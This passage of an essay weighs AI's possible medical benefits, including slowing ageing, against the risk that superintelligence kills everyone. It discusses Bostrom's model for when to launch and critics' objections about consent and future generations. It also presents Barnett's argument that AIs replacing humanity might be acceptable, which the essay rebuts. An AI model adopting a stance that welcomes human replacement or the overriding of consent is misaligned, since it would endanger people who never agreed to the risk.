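| Untreated | 105 | 628 |
| Treatment halves the risk immediately | 52 | 319 |
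| Treatment halves the speed at which risk grows | 102 | 552 |

If a treatment immediately halved the risk, a trial would show it within a year, so Amodei is right that powerful therapies are easier to test. Those should include real rejuvenation. A drug that only slowed ageing would look useless for the first year, and it would take about five years before the difference between treated and untreated people was hard to attribute to chance. Neither result would rule out harm that appears later, such as cancer.

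Investors also have to be willing to pay for trials. Teslo's example is osteoporosis, for which researchers have an unusually good animal model. Rats without ovaries lose bone much as women do after menopause, and testing drugs in these rats predicts so well which ones will work that 83.7% of late-stage osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with about 58% across all diseases. Yet only two candidates remain in late-stage development. Fractures are rare enough that a trial needs 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion. Even if AI made the effects of ageing drugs as predictable, their trials could still cost too much to attract investors.

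The usual solution is to measure biomarkers instead of lifespan, and *The Longevity Med Summit* concludes that clinical studies need them because lifespan is not a feasible main outcome. Amodei says that reliable biomarkers of ageing may be the most important missing tool. AI could help to find candidates, but regulators would still have to accept them. Even for bone density, which is easy to measure, Teslo describes a 12-year effort to get it accepted as a substitute for counting fractures. She attributes the delay to scattered data, weak funding and an opaque approval process. A more capable AI model would not fix any of these by itself.

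After approval, companies have to manufacture the treatment and patients have to get it. Amodei is fairly optimistic because successful medicines usually reach patients, but he guesses that only about half of AI's health benefits would reach the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. At the death rates in the table, about 16% of 60-year-olds would die during a ten-year wait, and death rates in poor countries are higher.

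### What a year's delay would cost

These obstacles make AI less useful to medicine, so a delay in AI would also postpone medical progress by less. Suppose that controlling ageing would take researchers another 50 years without AI, and that AI arriving today would make them ten times faster. They would finish in 5 years. If the AI arrived a year later, they would do one year's work without it and the other 49 years' worth in 4.9 years. They would finish after 5.9 years, so the delay would postpone the result by 0.9 years. If AI only doubled their speed, they would finish after 25 years, or 25.5 with the delay, a difference of half a year. In general, when AI multiplies the speed of research by *s*, each year of waiting postpones the result by 1 − 1/*s* years.

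An accelerationist who claims that a year's pause would delay medical progress by nearly a year has to defend a speed-up close to Amodei's. A critic who thinks trials will limit how much AI speeds up medicine can accept that a pause does some harm but estimate that the harm is much smaller. In the slower case, about two-thirds of today's 60-year-olds would die before the treatment arrived even without a pause.

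A pause in AI development also differs in length from the delay it causes. In September 2026, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, for its next model. He wrote that the delay would last at least six weeks and give the company time to improve security and alignment (making a model's behaviour match what people intend), as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

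Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that models AI progress, estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues.

Other measures would slow progress for longer than their names suggest. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. The wait applies to each new model, so the delays add up. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people at almost all intellectual work. The AI Futures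 Project wants to hold superintelligence back until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

The last column below shows how many of 100,000 people aged about 60 would die during each delay. This is close to an upper limit on the lives lost in that group, because it assumes that the delay would hold medicine back by its full length and that medicine would otherwise have saved everyone who died during it.

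| Measure | Estimated delay | Deaths among 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pause in pretraining | 2 to 3 days, for dangerous capabilities | 5 to 8 |
| 14-day wait for each new model | 37 days, for superintelligence | about 100 |
| 60-day wait for each new model | 126 days, for superintelligence | about 345 |
| No superintelligence until 2040 | 12 years, if it would otherwise come in 2028 | about 21,000 |

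The argument from lost lives is therefore weak against Anthropic's pause but strong against a delay until 2040. The assumed date of 2028 is only an example, but it is plausible. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can fully replace human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress.

Amodei accepts that AI would bring large medical benefits but rejects the last step of the argument. He has a personal reason to hurry, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of its benefits. But he thinks a modest delay is worthwhile because developers can use the extra time to make AI safer.

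### Could medical AI continue during a slowdown?

In its response to Andreessen, Fortune asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine. If developers could slow the most dangerous work and leave medical research alone, much of the supposed conflict between slowing AI and saving lives would disappear.

Existing AI can already do some of this. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is not a general-purpose intelligence, yet it won its creators a Nobel Prize. Biologists could also keep using existing models during a pause in training stronger ones. Amodei's proposed waiting period is narrower than such a pause. It would restrict using a new model to build better AI, but would not by itself stop anyone from using that model to study ageing.

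A long freeze would delay medical progress more. Amodei expects his tenfold speed-up to come from a virtual biologist that chooses the questions, designs the experiments and invents new methods, rather than from tools like AlphaFold, which he calls "a narrow tool in a narrow domain". Such a system would need much the same general abilities that worry people about advanced AI. Specialised systems might deliver a good part of the benefit, but nobody has shown how much. They would not all be safe either, because knowledge that helps to design a treatment can also help someone to design a biological weapon.

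Governments could also speed up ageing research in ways that don't depend on stronger AI. Teslo recommends copying Australia, where most early trials need an ethics committee's approval but only have to notify the regulator, and where sites can start giving drugs to patients about twice as fast as in the United States. *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs* estimates that more than 99% of research support from the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder, goes to work on one disease at a time. Moving a few per cent of that money to ageing itself would increase the field's share several times over, which is close to what de Grey asked for in 2005.

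## How much risk could the lives saved justify, and whose lives count?

Delaying AI might let many people die whom it could have saved, but launching superintelligence too early could kill everyone. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to work out how much of that risk people now alive should accept. He compares building superintelligence to heart surgery, while some other writers compare it to Russian roulette. The surgery might kill the patient, but it offers many more years to someone who would otherwise die of the disease. He argues that doing nothing isn't safe either, because about 170,000 people die every day.

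Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which counts the interests of people who exist and gives no value to creating new people. An impersonal view would also count everyone who might be born later, but he leaves that analysis for future work. The choice matters because a catastrophe that killed everyone would also prevent later generations from being born.

### Launching now or never

Bostrom's simplest model allows only two choices, launching superintelligence now or never. He assumes that people would live another 40 years on average if nobody ever launches it, which is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth minus its median age. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine permanently gives everyone a healthy 20-year-old's risk of death, about 0.07% a year, so people would live another 1,400 years on average.

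Let *x* be the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone. Launching now gives people (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years on average, and never launching gives them 40. The two are equal when *x* = 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If success gave people only 60 years instead of 1,400, the two would be equal when *x* = 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

The 97% figure compares launching with never launching and leaves out the option of waiting, so it doesn't mean that people should launch at any lower risk. If a year's work would cut the risk from 90% to 50%, launching at 90% would be foolish, even though it would be better than never launching.

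### How long to wait

Bostrom's next model includes waiting. Safety research lowers the catastrophe risk over time, but people die of ordinary causes in the meantime. The wait that gives people now alive the most years on average is

*t*\* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where

- *t*\* is the best wait, in years;
- *p*₀ is the catastrophe risk of launching today;
- *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk, so a fall of 10% a year gives *r* = −ln(0.9), or about 0.105;
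- *m*₀ is the yearly mortality hazard before the launch, 1/40 or 0.025;
- *m*₁ is the hazard after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.0007.

If the formula gives a negative number, launching immediately is best. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about 8 months. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes results for many other cases, some of which appear below.

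| Yearly fall in catastrophe risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waits are short when safety research is very slow, because waiting achieves little, and also when it is very fast, because the work is soon done. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) also warns that a pause without safety progress only prolongs people's exposure to the dangers of existing AI.

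The formula also implies that waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk drops to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). If the risk falls by 10% a year, that level is about 19%, whatever the initial risk. Someone who starts at 50% and waits the full 9.4 years would still launch with almost a one in five chance of killing everyone.

Bostrom expects safety research to progress rapidly when AGI is first built and more slowly after that. Before AGI exists, researchers have to work on weaker systems. Once they have it, they can test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to help with the research. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it fully, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He thinks the length of the pause should depend on safety tests, with a quick launch if the system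 keeps passing and a longer wait if it keeps failing.

He also lists over a dozen ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early, push development into secret programmes or become a permanent ban. He sees fewer of these dangers if a leading developer pauses to use its lead for extra precautions, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. He writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions".

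### What changes the answer

Bostrom said in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he had picked 1,400 years "somewhat arbitrarily". A longer life would hardly change the timing, since putting a million years into his formula only cuts the wait from 8 months to about 5. A much smaller gain would change it a lot, as the table shows for a risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. The 33% and the wait with discounting alone, both in the first row, are Bostrom's figures. The rest are new calculations from his formulas.

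| Assumption about success | Risk at which launching now equals never launching | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% | 8 months |
| 60 years | 33% | about 11 years |
| A 10% chance of 1,400 years, otherwise 60 | 79% | about 2.6 years |
| 1,400 years, with later years discounted by 3% a year | 44% | 2.6 years |
| A 10% chance of 1,400 years, otherwise 60, with the same discount | 19% | about 10 years |

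Many biologists doubt that anyone alive will reach escape velocity, but that doubt alone doesn't defeat Bostrom's argument. In the third row, a 10% chance of 1,400 years adds 140 years to the average, more than three times what people now have left. A large gamble can therefore raise life expectancy even for someone who thinks escape velocity is unlikely.

That result depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as one next year. With a 3% discount rate, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth as much. Philosophers disagree about whether it makes sense to care less about a year merely because it is later, but many people seem to. If people both discount the future and doubt that success would bring escape velocity, the break-even risk falls to 19%.

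Bostrom also tests other preferences. If life after a successful launch were twice as good as life now, launching immediately would be best at 20% risk, even with the 3% discount. If people also valued each extra year less the more years they already had, the best choice would be to wait about 13 months.

His assumption about deaths has a larger effect. A constant hazard of 1/40 a year gives people the right average time left, but it means that 2.5% of them die each year, which is too many in the early years. The 170,000 daily deaths that Bostrom cites come to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8% of the world's population. Most people alive today will die decades from now, when they are old, so about a third as many would die during a short wait as his model assumes.

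With a hazard of 0.8%, the risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile falls from about 19% to about 6%. The best wait for a 20% initial risk would then be almost 11 years instead of 8 months. The true best wait is somewhat shorter, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, and the level of risk worth accepting will rise with it. Even so, this correction strengthens the case for waiting, and it gives no reason to doubt the 1,400 years.

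Critics also objected that Bostrom neglects other routes to a longer life, such as medical research without superintelligence, or cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them). He does consider medical progress, writing that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch AGI in 50 years, because most of them could expect to live to see it. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. He replied to critics that he agreed progress in either field would justify longer waits, but that longevity research has been slow and hardly anyone signs up for cryonics.

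This is a problem for accelerationists who rely on de Grey. If repairing the damage of ageing is mainly a matter of funding, as he argues, people could reach escape velocity without superintelligence and would have less reason to risk their lives on it. The argument for hurrying is strongest if escape velocity is achievable but human researchers are unlikely to reach it soon on their own.

### Do people who don't exist yet count?

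Bostrom himself made a well-known argument for putting safety before speed. His paper "Astronomical Waste" (2003) takes the impersonal view, on which the largest loss from extinction is all the people who would otherwise have lived later. He now summarises the paper as showing that even very long delays can in theory be best if they make extinction less likely.

On the impersonal view, the lives lost to ageing during a delay hardly affect whether it is worthwhile. If humanity could last another 100 million years, for example, waiting a year would give up about one hundred-millionth of that future, so it would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than one in 100 million. In Bostrom's person-affecting model, by contrast, with a 20% risk, a year's wait has to reduce the risk by about two percentage points.

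Matthew Barnett rejects this conclusion in his January 2026 essay because he thinks the effects of present choices on the far future are too uncertain to outweigh the interests of billions of living people. This is a good reason to distrust most plans for the distant future, but the long-term effect of extinction is unusually easy to predict. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, pointed out in the debate over Bostrom's paper that we can know a country has no future if everyone in it is dead without making a detailed forecast.

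Barnett also argues that if AIs replaced humans, they might carry on civilisation, whereas an asteroid that wiped out complex life would end it. The AIs could keep building and learning, and their lives might be worth as much as ours. Someone who takes an impersonal view shouldn't prefer humans just for their species. But nobody knows whether such AIs would be conscious or would value anything worth valuing. Barnett replies that their civilisation could as easily be better than ours as worse. Even if he is right, that uncertainty is a reason to find out before taking the risk, because a delay would allow time for research and extinction would be permanent.

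A flourishing AI civilisation would not help the people it replaced, either. Barnett accepts that human extinction would be terrible for everyone then alive, and that his case for faster AI depends largely on the risk being low. If he is right about the far future, the decision depends on the interests of living people, which Bostrom's model addresses. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, some delay is best even under that model.

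### What do living people want?

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argued in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that Bostrom had left out much of what living people care about. They want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. A total of quality-adjusted life years does not include these wishes.

Bostrom replied that he had considered people's concern for their families. Grandparents might accept a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but younger people might want an earlier one for their parents, and he thinks these preferences roughly cancel out. He agreed that a wish for the world not to end matters, but said it belonged in the analysis he had set aside. He wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct, and sees it as one part of a more complex moral view.

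Habryka thought the view that only existing people's welfare counts was too implausible to guide decisions for society. He wrote that earlier generations who followed it would have gambled everything on very slim chances of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago. He also expected almost any politician to be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if all living people stayed happy until they died. The view can't explain that reaction.

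Bostrom answered that governments come closer to serving existing citizens than to serving all possible future people equally. They spend much less on preventing climate change and storing nuclear waste than on benefits for living people, and they leave debts for later generations to pay. Barnett made a similar case from private behaviour. Birth rates are falling, people discount the future in their own finances, and in a survey by Schubert and colleagues, people asked in the most straightforward way did not find human extinction uniquely bad.

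This evidence shows that people care less about future generations than about themselves and their families, which Habryka had already granted, but it doesn't show that they don't care at all. Even a little concern is enough to change the timing of the launch. Another commenter recalculated Bostrom's 8-month case for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. Their average remaining life would fall from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the wait would grow from 8 months to 11 years. By Bostrom's formula, the extra time would cut the risk at launch from about 19% to about 6%. Nobody has measured how much people would give up, but people who gave up 10% would still expect to live 25 times as long as people do now.

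### Who gets to accept the risk?

One commenter objected that the model would equally justify killing 97% of people to give the other 3% very long lives. Bostrom writes in a footnote that the catastrophe risk can stand for the expected share of people who die, which allows this reading. The average number of years lived is the same whether everyone faces a 97% chance of death or 97% of people are certain to die. Most people would find the second option monstrous, yet it is better for future generations because the survivors could have children.

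Bostrom replied that the simple model was meant to show only when launching raises life expectancy, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that killing a random share of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers match, and that some people would object to such unequal results. These answers are reasonable, but they bring in rights and fairness, which his calculations leave out, so a gain in average life expectancy is not enough to justify the risk.

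In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has long written about the risks of AI, objects that Bostrom "says not a word about consent" from the people whose lives a launch would put at risk. Häggström admits that requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. He expects that most people would reject even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. This is a guess, but a survey could easily test it.

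Kulveit had made a similar point with the surgery analogy, arguing that Bostrom's analysis gives the patient no say. Bostrom replied that a patient can make the final decision and still benefit from an analysis of the risks, and that people can study the effects of a launch without settling who should decide on it. Barnett sees a pause as something governments would impose by force, and compares it to holding a gun to a surgeon's head while the patient dies. People who would gladly take the risk haven't consented to a pause either.

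Both policies could therefore lead to the deaths of people who never agreed to them. But a pause leaves people with the life expectancy they already have and may deny them a treatment that doesn't yet exist, whereas a failed launch kills people who had refused to take part and might have lived for decades. Most legal and moral traditions treat killing someone as worse than failing to save them, so the launch needs consent more than the pause does.

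Häggström also accuses Bostrom of giving himself an excuse, because readers will take away a case for rushing ahead while Bostrom can say that he was only exploring one moral view. Kulveit had made much the same prediction, and Bostrom called it plausible. The charge is partly fair. Bostrom states his assumptions clearly in both the title and the text, but he presents the surgery analogy as the right one without repeating that it depends on those assumptions.

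Even people who cared only about their own survival would disagree about when to launch. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor generally have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch, so giving priority to the worst off favours speed. Someone who thinks 70 years are a full life would favour a longer wait, to protect the young.

Age alone can lead people to prefer very different launch dates. Suppose the yearly risk of death is 1% at 60 and grows by 10% with each year of age, while the catastrophe risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. In a version of Bostrom's model with these death rates, an 80-year-old would do best to launch immediately, a 60-year-old to wait about four and a half years, and a 40-year-old to wait about 14. Heart patients can each choose their own date for surgery, but these three people would all face the same launch date.
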